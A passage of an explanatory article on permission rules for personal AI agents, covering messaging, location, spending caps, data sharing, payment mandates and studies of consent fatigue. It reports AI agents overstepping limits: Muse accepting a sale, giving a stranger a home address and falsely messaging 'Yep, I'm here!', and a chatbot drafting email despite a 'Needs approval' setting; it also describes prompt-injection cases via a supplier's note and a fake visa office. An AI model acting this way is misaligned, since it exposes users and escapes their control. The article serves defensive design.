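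A permission rule works only on actions that pass through a check. If the agent already has functions for email and the calendar, turning off screen control and typed commands may protect the owner more than adding another rule, because it leaves the agent fewer ways around the existing rules.

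## Writing rules for messages, location, purchases and data sharing

Even when every action passes through a check, the rules need names, amounts and times that an answer like "Ask me first" leaves out. An invented owner shows how many. Ilse is a physiotherapist in Ghent whose agent answers messages, orders supplies, arranges evenings with friends and is trying to sell her old bicycle. She has turned off screen control and typed commands, so the agent works only through named tools, and each call states a recipient, a price or whatever else the tool needs. The software asked her four questions and let her add a sentence to each answer:

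| Question | Ilse's answer | If no rule matches |
|---|---|---|
| May the assistant send messages for you? | Simple replies to people I know. Show me the rest first. | Ask |
| May it tell people where you are? | Roughly, when I'm about to meet a friend. Nobody gets to follow me. | Ask |
| May it buy things for you? | Up to €30 an order and €100 a month, from shops I already use. | Ask |
| May it pass on your personal details? | Only what a job needs, to whoever is doing the job. | Never |

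If a call falls under several questions, the software decides each one separately and applies the strictest result. The last default is stricter than the others because online forms ask for many details that a job doesn't need, and if each one triggered a prompt, Ilse would soon approve them without reading.

### Messages

```
rule "drafts"
    when  the call saves text that nobody else can see
    then  ALLOW

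rule "simple replies"
    when  the call answers a message
    and   Ilse herself has written to every recipient's address before
    and   the reply has no attachment and no link to a file
    and   the commitment check returns "no"
    then  ALLOW

rule "patient files"
    when  the call sends a file, or a link to a file, from "Patients"
    then  NEVER
```

The first rule depends on who can see the text, because "draft" means different things in different tools. A draft email stays in Ilse's folder, but a comment in a shared document is visible to her colleagues as soon as the agent writes it. Some mail tools use the same function for saving drafts and sending messages, and a setting controls whether the message is sent.

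Meta's agent Muse offers a simpler choice. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), users decide whether it may only read their mail or also send it, and it checks with them before sending an email. Ilse doesn't want to see every reply, so her second rule has to describe which ones her agent can safely send without showing her.

"People I know" needs a definition that code can apply. Ilse's rule counts only addresses she has personally written to. Her address book would be a poor test, because mail programs often add entries automatically. Counting everyone who has written to her would be worse, since a stranger could qualify by writing first. Messages sent by the agent don't count, or one approved reply to a stranger would make every later reply to them automatic. The software compares addresses, not display names, because anyone can call their account "Mum". In a group chat, every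 current member has to meet the definition.

Links to files get the same treatment as attachments because they can give away more. The recipient may see later versions of the file, or the whole folder. A reply can also quote the earlier conversation. If the agent copies in Ilse's accountant, he receives everything the others wrote before he joined. Software can prevent this by removing the quoted text whenever the list of recipients changes.

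Commitments are harder to detect. Calling a tool named "accept invitation" commits Ilse regardless of the text, so code can recognise it. In free text, "yes" might answer "Is the clinic open on Friday?" or "Will you take my shift?" Ilse's software gives a separate language model the incoming message and the proposed reply, and asks whether the reply agrees to a time, a price or a task. The reply can go out only if the model answers with a clear "no". This is the weakest condition in the rule, because whoever wrote the incoming message can try to mislead the model. To keep a model out of the decision, Ilse could approve a few fixed sentences, such as "Ilse has your message and will answer tonight", and let the agent send only those.

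| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell her brother which bus goes to the stadium, after he asked | Runs |
| Email a treatment plan from "Patients" to a colleague she writes to every day | Blocked, although the recipient is known |
| Answer "Should be fine!" when a colleague asks whether she could cover Saturday | Doubtful, because the colleague may take it as a promise and the model may not |

### Location

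Ilse's second answer covers what the agent may tell others. Phone settings already control part of what it may learn. Android and iOS both let an owner give an app an approximate position instead of a precise one, and an agent that receives only the approximate position can't leak the exact one from the phone's sensor. But Ilse's agent needs her precise position to work out when she should leave for a train, so her rules have to limit what it passes on.

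```
rule "on my way"
    when  the call tells one person where Ilse is
    and   that person is on her "friends" list
    and   a meeting with them that Ilse has accepted starts within an hour
    and   the place is no narrower than a district of the city
    and   the agent has told them fewer than 3 times today
    then  ALLOW

rule "no following"
    when  the call shares a position that keeps updating
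    then  NEVER
```

The word "accepted" matters because many calendars display an invitation before anyone has answered it. Without that condition, a friend could learn where Ilse was just by sending her an invitation.

The limit of three prevents repeated answers from letting someone track Ilse. An agent that answers "where are you?" every five minutes provides tracking without ever using a live-sharing tool. Rounding her position to a district protects her less than it seems to when answers are frequent, because a change of district reveals that she is near the boundary. A live-sharing link, by contrast, takes a single tool call, so the check has only one chance to stop sharing that may go on for hours.

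Suppose that 20 minutes before dinner, Ilse's friend Joris asks where she is. The software lets the agent reply that she is in the city centre. When the organiser of her cycling club asks for a link to her live location for Sunday's ride, the software stops the agent from sending it. Ilse might have wanted to share that link, but she had said the agent should not send one to anybody, though she can still share it herself.

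Many disclosures of location involve no location tool. A photo may contain the coordinates of where it was taken, but software can delete them and send the picture rather than block the message. Calendar entries can also reveal location. A colleague who wants to find a free hour needs only the times when Ilse is busy, but the entry might read "Lisbon, 3–10 May", which also reveals that her flat will be empty. The software can send the times and leave out the title and place.

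A shop that delivers to Ilse's home learns where she lives, which she can avoid by using a parcel locker. If the shop needs her home address, her software treats it as a personal detail under the fourth question. The software also searches outgoing messages for her street and postcode, but this misses descriptions such as "the yellow house opposite the bakery".

It's unclear which rule applies when a colleague asks whether Ilse is free at three and her agent drafts the reply "No, she's at the dentist on Korenmarkt." If the software classifies the reply as location sharing, Ilse gets a permission prompt, because the colleague isn't on her friends list. If it classifies the reply only as a short message to someone she knows, the message is sent without a prompt.

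### Purchases

```
rule "small orders"
    when  the call places an order
    and   Ilse has bought from this shop before
    and   the full price, with delivery and fees, is stated and at most €30
    and   the order does not renew by itself
    and   spent + reserved + this price is at most €100 for the month
    then  ALLOW

rule "monthly limit"
    when  the call places an order
    and   spent + reserved + this price is more than €100 for the month
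    then  NEVER
```

Suppose the agent tries to place four orders of €28 in May, each under the €30 limit per order. The first three bring the month's total to €84. The fourth would raise it to €112, which is over the monthly limit, so the software blocks it. A program that checked only the price of each order would have allowed all four.

The €30 cap determines when Ilse sees a prompt, but an agent can stay under it by splitting a €56 order in two, perhaps only because the items come from different sellers. The €100 cap limits what she can lose without noticing. Larger orders that she approves also count towards the €100, and once it is used up she has to place any further orders herself.

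"A month" also needs a definition. With calendar months, the agent could spend €100 on 31 May and another €100 on 1 June. Limiting the total over the last 30 days prevents that. If each shop had a separate budget, the total limit would rise every time Ilse tried a new shop. To address this, Dakota's payment documentation requires an overall ceiling, on the amount or the number of payments, before anyone can add a payee to an agent's permission.

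Groceries are the doubtful case, because a supermarket may estimate €28.50 for an order and charge €31.20 after weighing the vegetables. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an agent must attach a machine-checkable proof to each tool call, showing that the call keeps to agreed terms. Its example is a trip with a budget of €2,000, including fees. The budget counts committed amounts, and each booking states the most the hotel can charge. Ilse's software could likewise use the highest amount the supermarket might charge. If the supermarket won't give one, the order fails the condition that the full price is stated, and she gets a prompt.

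#### Two orders at once

The running total can fail when the agent works on two errands at the same time. Suppose it has spent €56 and tries to place two €28 orders:

| Step | What happens | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The check for order A reads the total | €56 |
| 2 | The check for order B reads the total | €56 |
| 3 | Order A passes, because 56 + 28 = 84 | €56 |
| 4 | Order B passes, because 56 + 28 = 84 | €56 |
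| 5 | Both payments go through | €112 |

Both sums are right, but neither includes the other order. The remedy is to set money aside before paying. Let S be the money spent, R the money reserved and p the price of the new order. The software approves the order only if

S + R + p ≤ 100

and in the same step adds p to R. Order A passes with 56 + 0 + 28 = 84, and R becomes 28. Order B then gives 56 + 28 + 28 = 112, so the software refuses it. When a payment succeeds, the software removes p from R and adds the amount actually charged to S. When an order fails, it only removes p from R, and order B can try again.

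The test and the reservation have to form a single atomic (indivisible) step. Otherwise, order B's test could run between A's test and A's reservation, and the original error would return.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) shows the effect with the cost of running language models, where the arithmetic is the same. In its experiment, three tasks costing 23 units each shared a budget of 60. When the program checked the budget before each task and recorded the cost afterwards, all three tasks passed the check and spent 69 units in total, in all 30 runs. When the program used a lock and reserved each task's cost in advance, no run went over budget. The model's settings made the runs nearly identical, so they show how the error happens but give little evidence of how often. Khan also found the same pattern in 11 entries of a catalogue of budget problems reported in public software projects.

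The program reserved 31 units for each task, so two tasks would have needed 62, and it let only one through, although the two together would have used only 46. Similarly, if Ilse's supermarket quotes a maximum price well above what an order is likely to cost, her software will refuse orders she could afford.

If the connection drops during payment, the software can't tell whether the shop charged the card, so it should keep the money reserved until the shop or the card company confirms what happened. If Ilse runs one agent on her phone and another on her laptop, both have to use the same ledger. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a ledger of this kind, which stops two agents from spending the same remaining budget. It also ties each approval to the exact action and to the state of the ledger when the approval is given, so an order whose price had changed would need a new approval.

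### A signed record of what the owner approved

The ledger limits Ilse's agent, but the shop and her card company can't see the ledger. If she disputes a charge, they have only her word for what she allowed. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, gives them signed evidence. A digital signature lets anyone check that the holder of a particular key approved a document and that nobody has changed it since.

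AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls these documents mandates. A checkout mandate goes to the shop and covers what the agent is buying. A payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the money. If Ilse is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The shop signs the final checkout, with its items and price, and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent prepares both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run without a language model.
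3. Ilse reads the checkout on that screen and signs.
4. The company that supplies her card details checks the payment mandate, and the shop checks the checkout mandate.
5. The shop and the payment processor return signed receipts.

The payment mandate contains a hash, a short code computed from the contents of the shop's checkout. If someone changed the basket, the code would no longer match, and the payment would fail the check.

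If Ilse is absent, she signs "open" mandates beforehand. These state limits and name a key that belongs to the agent. The agent later signs the "closed" mandates for a specific purchase with that key. The shop and the card company receive both and must compare them using ordinary code. The limits in AP2's *Payment Mandate* can express much of Ilse's rule:

```
{ "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "EUR", "max": 3000 }
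{ "type": "payment.budget", "currency": "EUR", "max": 100.00 }
{ "type": "payment.agent_recurrence", "frequency": "ON_DEMAND" }
```

A fourth limit would list Ilse's usual shops. The numbers look inconsistent because amount ranges are defined in cents, so 3000 means €30, while the documentation's example budget appears to use whole units. One of its amount-range examples also uses decimals, which contradicts the definition. A developer who misread the unit could turn Ilse's €30 cap into €3,000.

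The budget covers everything the agent spends under one mandate and doesn't reset each month. To set a limit of €100 a month, Ilse would have to sign a new mandate each month and let the old one expire. The specification requires whoever checks the budget to add each approved amount to a running total for future checks, but its description of the budget doesn't mention reservations, so a careless implementation could repeat the €112 error. The specification does tell the agent not to present an open mandate again until the previous attempt has been rejected, presumably except where a recurrence limit permits reuse. But this rule depends on the agent obeying it, and the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker.

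Of these limits, FARIGATE, a commercial gateway for agent payments, enforces amount ranges and lists of payees, but its first cloud version records budgets and recurrence limits without enforcing them. All four of Ilse's €28 orders would therefore pass. The gateway also records which limits it did not enforce, which would at least help in a dispute.

The mandates should be most useful in disputes. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for sign-in standards, says fraud investigators and regulators will ask what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the payment stayed within those bounds. Signed mandates and receipts can show all three, but they can't show that Ilse understood the limits. The specification also leaves the handling of disputes to others.

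AP2 is still an early standard. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced the transfer along with version 0.2, which added support for payments made while the user is absent. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reported in April that a working group chaired by Mastercard and Visa members would review and develop AP2. In late July, Lumar, which analyses websites, rated adoption as "early pilots" and knew of no verified production use by a third party. Separately, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that EMVCo, which maintains the standards for chip cards, was developing a way for shops, banks and networks to see what a consumer had authorised an agent to do.

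### What European law ties to an approval

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), Ilse's bank must usually ask for two independent proofs of identity, such as a fingerprint and possession of her phone, before an online payment. This is called strong customer authentication. For remote payments, the approval must be tied to one amount and one payee, and it becomes invalid if either changes. An agent that gets Ilse to approve €28 for a stationery shop therefore can't use that approval to pay €45 or to pay someone else.

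The approval doesn't cover what is in the basket, so the bank has no reason to object if the agent orders the wrong item for €28 from the right shop. An AP2 checkout mandate would show which item Ilse had approved with her signature.

PSD2's technical rules also let banks skip authentication for a remote payment of up to €30 if earlier payments since the last authentication total no more than €100, or if there have been no more than five of them. Ilse's caps use the same figures, but the bank's total leaves out the current payment. When the agent places its fourth €28 order, the earlier ones total €84, so the bank may let it through without asking her, even though it brings the month's total to €112. Ilse still needs her own ledger to enforce her monthly cap.

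An open mandate is hard to fit into the law because Ilse signs it before anyone knows the amount or the shop. The closest arrangement is a subscription, where the customer authenticates once and the shop starts the later charges. Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* reports that the EU's planned reform makes the treatment of these merchant-initiated payments clearer. But an agent acts for the buyer, so the same treatment may not apply.

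That reform consists of a third directive (PSD3) and a Payment Services Regulation. Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reported that member states' ambassadors approved the agreed package on 22 April 2026. Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) expected formal adoption that spring and publication by early summer. Most of the regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. On that timetable, the new rules would start in spring 2028, and PSD2 governs Ilse's payments until then.

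### Data sharing

Ilse's fourth answer, "only what a job needs", can't be a list of secrets, because the same detail is harmless in one place and harmful in another. She gives her phone number to restaurants and would not want it on a public listing. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed, judges each flow of information by whether it suits the setting. Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, describe a flow by five things:

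- the type of data
- the subject, whom the data is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the terms of transfer, meaning the purpose or condition under which the sender shares the data

In their example, a user has let an agent give a bank their full Social Security number to open an account. The bank now asks for part of the number for the same purpose. The earlier approval covers the new request, since part of the number is less sensitive than all of it and nothing else has changed. If a shop made the request instead, the earlier approval would not determine whether the agent may share the number.

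Ilse's rules name the same five things, with her agent always as the sender:

```
rule "needed for the job"
    when  the call gives details about Ilse to a company
    and   the call belongs to an order or booking with that company
    and   this list pairs the company with the detail:
              shop         name, delivery address
              restaurant   name, phone number
              airline      name, date of birth, passport number
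    then  ALLOW

rule "other people"
    when  the call gives out details about anyone except Ilse
    then  ASK

rule "home address"
    when  the call gives Ilse's home address to a private person
    then  ASK
```

The agent may send Ilse's address to the stationery shop with an order. If the shop's form also asks for her date of birth, no rule covers it, so the default blocks the agent from sharing it. The order may then fail if the field is compulsory, but Ilse can fill it in herself or buy elsewhere.

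The list has to be hers because people reasonably disagree about what it should contain. Michael and Roesner give the example of a product that sends passport details only to recognised airlines. That rule fails both a customer who books through a specialist travel service and one who never wants an agent to send a passport number.

A rule about recipients also helps against injected instructions, as in Progent's Slack example. In Ciliberto and colleagues' example contract, only the consulate may receive the traveller's passport, so the check blocks an emailed request for it from a fake visa office. The agent can't copy the passport into a message either, since the checking program holds the document and never shows the agent its contents.

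The doubtful case is sharing information about someone else. Ilse books a table for six, and the restaurant asks about allergies. The agent knows from an old message that her friend Pieter can't eat nuts. Meta advertises a similar ability, saying that Muse remembers friends' dietary restrictions before it sends invitations. Pieter would probably want the kitchen to know, but this is health information, and he gave it to Ilse, not the restaurant. The agent asks Ilse whether to share it, but she may not know what he would prefer either. The law gives people in Pieter's position some rights.

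### How Muse gave away a home address

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day and without his knowledge, Muse had accepted an offer, given the buyer Robb's home address and sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account when the buyer arrived late at night, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reports that the buyer had driven half an hour to an empty home and left angry.

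Robb learned that the disclosure came down to "always allow" permissions. He had granted them when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address, and he had assumed that Muse would still check before sharing the address or accepting an offer. The five parts of the flow show how far his assumption was from what happened:

| | What Robb expected | What happened |
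|---|---|---|
| Type of data | Pickup address | Pickup address, and a false statement that he was there |
| Subject | Robb | Robb |
| Sender | Muse, after checking with him | Muse, on its own |
| Recipient | A buyer he had accepted | A stranger whose offer Muse had accepted |
| Terms | After he had agreed to the sale | When the buyer asked, before Robb knew of the sale |

A permission for "Marketplace" does not distinguish between the two columns. The address was already in the profile, and sellers do give addresses to buyers. The problems were the choice of recipient and the missing agreement, and the permission set no conditions on either.

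Meta promises that Muse checks before sensitive actions, and gives emails and purchases as examples. Those examples don't cover chatting with a buyer on Marketplace or accepting an offer for the user's own keyboard. But giving a stranger a home address is surely sensitive, and many users would expect the promise to cover it.

Ilse's rules would have stopped the same sale of her bicycle at several points. The buyer is a stranger, so even a first reply would wait for her approval. Accepting the offer is a commitment. Her "home address" rule requires a prompt whatever else she has allowed, and a useful prompt would name the buyer, the price and the pickup time. "Yep, I'm here!" reveals where she is, or claims to, and the buyer isn't on her friends list. The price needs one more rule. Los Angeles Times reports that, for another item, Muse suggested Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum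 he had set, an error that Meta acknowledged. Code can compare an offer with a minimum without interpreting any text:

```
rule "lowest price"
    when  the call accepts or proposes a price for something Ilse is selling
    and   the price is below her minimum for that item
    then  NEVER
```

This works only if the tool puts the price in its own field. If the agent negotiates in free text, the software first has to find the price in the message, and a message like "I could knock a hundred off" doesn't state the final price.

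Afterwards Robb told Muse, "Don't agree for pickup unless you check with me." That is close to the rule he needed, but he only typed it into the chat, and the model might not follow it. He got protection he could rely on later, when he disconnected Muse from most of his apps.

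## Deciding when to interrupt the user

Three of Ilse's four defaults are "ask", so she gets a runtime prompt for much of what her rules don't settle. These prompts protect her only if she reads them. She sees patients all day and will answer many of them between appointments. After a few weeks of harmless requests, she will have good reason to stop reading them.

### Why approving unread pays

Suppose that 1 prompt in 100 concerns something Ilse doesn't want. If she approves everything, she is right 99 times, and each time the agent carries on at once. Reading the prompts takes time and almost never changes her answer. Put roughly, reading a prompt is worth the effort when

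p × d × L > c

Here p is the share of prompts she would want to refuse, d is the chance that reading reveals the problem, L is the loss if the action goes ahead, and c is the time spent reading. If reading takes 10 seconds and always reveals the problem, the loss has to exceed 1,000 seconds of her time, or about 17 minutes. Unwanted travel insurance that she can cancel in five minutes falls below that threshold, while losing a folder of patient records exceeds it many times over. But she can't tell the two requests apart until she reads them, so if she gets used to approving requests like the insurance without reading, she will also approve the deletion.

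### How closely people read

Phone users often ignored permission requests long before AI agents began making them. In 2012, when Android still listed an app's permissions before installation, Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions.

*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed software practitioners who use agents about permission requests. Of the 107 who answered those questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People probably understate their own carelessness, so the true figures may be worse.

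Records of what users clicked avoid that problem but are harder to interpret. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code, in which a model reviews actions in the user's place (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* justified auto mode partly by noting that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither number proves that people had stopped reading, because a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were fine.

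Planting a dangerous request is a better test. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

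The decline fits consent fatigue, but roughly five in six testers missed the command even when they had seen few prompts. Some may already have been in the habit of approving prompts without checking them, and others may not have recognised the danger. They were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Anthropic has an interest in the result, since the study compared people with its own automatic reviewer.

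### What 290 reports of damaged files show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) begins with 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The reports include 158 cases of confirmed harm and 49 demonstrated attacks, and the rest describe weaknesses that had not yet caused known damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work.

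User review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of them, actions ran with automatic approval, typically because the user had switched to a mode with no approval prompts. In 31, the prompt lacked information the user needed to decide. Six reports involved both problems.

The two groups need different remedies. Better wording will not help someone who has switched off prompts, and closer reading would not have helped with a prompt such as `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code the file contains. In the inequality above, d is close to zero for such a prompt, so ignoring the prompt is sensible even when the possible loss is large.

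Public reports are not a representative sample, because people rarely post about uneventful sessions, so the study can't show how often unread approvals cause harm. User review was not the most common cause. Mistakes by the model contributed to 168 reports, and failures in the software around it contributed to 218.

### Asking less often

Designers have several ways to protect an owner's attention, and each has a cost:

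| Remedy | What Ilse would notice | What it could cost her |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer prompts | Routine actions run without a question | An unwanted action runs among them |
| Grouped approval | Five orders wait in one list until lunch | She overlooks one bad order, or a good one sells out |
| Prompts only for costly or irreversible actions | A question about the bicycle's buyer, but none about printer paper | Small losses add up |
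| Undo | The agent tidies her files and she can restore them | She has to notice the mistake in time |
| Limited scope | One answer covers future orders from one shop | A limit that suited one order is wrong for another |

Removing harmless prompts makes the remaining ones more worth reading. If software could drop 90 of Ilse's 99 harmless requests, she would need to refuse 1 in 10 of the remaining prompts, and reading them would save time overall if a wrong approval lost her more than 100 seconds. Standing rules can remove some prompts. In Yan's experiment, they cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. However, it is difficult to know which requests are harmless.

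Auto mode gives that judgement to a reviewer model. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. In the planted-command study, the reviewer blocked 89% of the commands, and people caught only six that it missed. On real cases, Anthropic found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls from employees but let through 17% of 52 actions that had gone too far. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

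In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, doesn't authorise overwriting the shared record of earlier changes. A personal assistant would face the same difficulty with "sort out my subscriptions".

Automatic review can also leave owners unsure when they will be asked for approval. Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but the chatbot created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their request. The only way they found to prevent this was to block the tool. A draft is a mild case, but owners who choose to be asked should be able to rely on that setting.

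#### One question for several actions

Grouping requests replaces a series of small questions with one about the whole job. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. That suggests they give plans more thought, although a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous.

A plan also leaves out details that the agent hasn't discovered yet. "Book the ride and tell my roommate" doesn't include the insurance that the booking page will offer, so approving the plan shouldn't count as approving whatever happens while the agent carries it out. Adding checkpoints is one way to address this. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that Zhou and colleagues found that 48 participants preferred confirming progress during a task to confirming everything at the end.

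#### Saving prompts for serious actions

In the practitioners' survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same about unexpected requests. A system that asked only about serious actions would build on this tendency.

However, it would have to judge seriousness by more than price. Ilse's €28 orders are trivial one at a time but not together. Reading a private message costs nothing and changes nothing, but nobody can undo its disclosure to the agent's provider.

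### Undo in place of approval

Undo reduces the loss from a mistake, so the agent can act first and the user can review the result. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which provides undo for files. It holds an agent's changes in a separate area and leaves the original files alone. It also saves a snapshot after each command, so the agent can inspect what the command did and go back. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, moved or deleted, and only the user can decide whether to keep the changes.

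In tests of YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of the task, but YoloFS still held them for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, and needed less input from the user with it.

A tired owner can skim a list of 200 changed files during final review as easily as a prompt. But the owner can at least see what the agent did, rather than guess from a command what it might do. Programmers seem comfortable with final review, and 73.9% of the practitioners surveyed said they manually review an agent's changes.

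Undo also depends on someone noticing the harm. In the reports in Zhong and colleagues' study that recorded whether and when users noticed, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. The unnoticed cases typically involved stolen passwords or keys, which undo cannot recover. YoloFS therefore still asks before an agent reads a sensitive file. For example, if a program the agent installed tries to read the key that logs the owner in to other computers, YoloFS stops it and asks about that file.

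Changes to files are easy to undo because the software controls both the original and the changed version. A mail program could hold Ilse's messages for a minute so she could stop one, but after that the recipient has it. An order may be cancellable until the shop packs it, though the agent can't guarantee that unless the shop does.

### Permissions with limits

Choosing "Always allow" ends the interruptions but usually grants the agent too much access. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt that Codex showed when a user asked it to replace one word in one file. The prompt displayed a line of shell code and included an option to always allow its editing command, which can also change other files. Users also write broad rules themselves. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some typed commands. Anthropic found that many of those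 rules, such as one allowing any Python program, let the agent run almost anything.

ConLeash's scoped prompts let the user limit a permission, for example to emailing certain files to certain people. Li and colleagues had 16 people use both these prompts and ordinary ones, which offer only to allow a tool once or always. Participants chose a scoped "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% for the unscoped "always allow" in ordinary prompts. Under ConLeash, 41.9% of calls ran without a new prompt because an earlier answer covered them. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

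People may be willing to give lasting permission when they can see where it ends. But the researchers recruited participants through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, so they probably had more technical experience than most phone owners. A short study also can't show whether people still choose scopes carefully after a month. And the 46.3% measures how often people granted a lasting permission, not whether they picked the right limit, since someone in a hurry could choose the widest option every time.

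In 50 real agent sessions, ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond what the user had approved. Missing the other 13 is a drawback of asking less often, because a prompt for every call would at least have shown them to the user.

*Let the Agent Do It?* also warns against letting software treat repeated approval as a stable preference. Ten quick taps on "Allow" may only mean that the owner was tired. If the software then offers to make the permission permanent, it is basing a lasting rule on approvals the owner gave without paying attention.

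### Comparing designs with simulated users

In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of involving users in an agent's permission decisions. They built software that can run the same agent with different permission assistants, the components that decide when to consult the user and what to do with the answer. They tested all six in three scenarios with three synthetic responders, programs that answer in place of a person.

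User input could substantially improve privacy and security, and help from AI could reduce the effort of deciding. No design was best in every context. Brigham and colleagues give an example of why a model can't simply replace the user. Someone emails an agent to ask for the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a cousin or a stranger, and perhaps only the user knows which.

One assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule. Yan notes that in these tests, a rule that suited one case sometimes didn't fit a later one. If Ilse lets the agent send the reunion details to her cousin, it shouldn't treat that as permission to send them to anyone who claims to be family.

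Simulated users make a fair comparison possible because every design faces the same behaviour. A researcher can also make them careless and see how much protection remains, which would be hard to arrange with volunteers. But the researcher chooses how they are careless, so the test can show what happens if a user stops reading after 20 prompts, but not whether real people stop after 20 or 200. Simulation also can't measure how tiring people find the questions, so the finding about effort needs confirming with people. Michael and Roesner add that the six assistants represent a range of possible designs and are not commercial products. The results therefore don't rank the agents people can buy.

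### What a good prompt contains

A prompt should state the exact effect, who receives what, how much it costs, and whether the owner can undo it. Consider the sale of Ilse's bicycle. "Allow the assistant to use Marketplace?" mentions none of these. A better prompt would look like this:

```
Accept €180 from Dirk for your bicycle?

When an agent asks for approval, it can show the user what the action will do, which of their instructions applies, and what can be undone. For example, it might tell the user that Dirk will get their home address and come on Saturday at 10:00. It would then quote their instruction, "Simple replies to people I know. Show me the rest first," and explain that they can cancel the sale but can't take back the address.

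[ Accept ]   [ Accept, but meet elsewhere ]   [ Refuse ]
```

The middle button matters because the agent has combined two decisions. Ilse may like the price but not want a stranger at her door. If she could only choose yes or no, she would have to accept both or lose the sale.

Ordinary code should take the name, price and address from the tool call, not from the agent's description. A change to any of them should cancel the user's approval, as with Ilse's orders.

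Even exact values may not show what earlier steps did, as with the compressed archive in the ConLeash example. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". An instruction hidden in a supplier's note makes the agent copy individual invoices into a file named `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor.

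The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each kind. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact values in the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact values, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
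| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the last version, the statement about the invoices was that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. This wasn't marked as a violation, so the volunteer still had to compare it with the original limit. The statement included links to the steps behind it.

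Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of the combined statement over the log is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the combined statement reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points more than the log did, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, each version led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

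A clear statement can also mislead if the software behind it misses a violation. In a separate test, the program that tracks earlier steps detected 89.2% of 120 violations. An owner who relied entirely on its statements could miss about one in ten violations.

Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, and participants answered at most 14, including practice, so the study measures how well people judge requests when they have reason to be alert. Even then, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests with the best prompt. The detailed prompts were also noticeably more demanding than the short description. At 33 seconds each, 100 detailed prompts would take 55 minutes. Ilse might spend that long on a few serious decisions over a month, but not on a day's errands.

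## Predicting answers the user has not given

Answering a hundred well-designed prompts would still take Ilse nearly an hour, so software could try to predict her answers instead. Suppose a florist's order form asks for her phone number. Her list lets shops have only her name and address, so the default blocks the number. Software might predict that she would share it because she has given her number to restaurants, because people who answer like her usually give it to florists, or because she once wrote that she doesn't mind delivery companies calling her.

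### A saved rule or a new prediction each time

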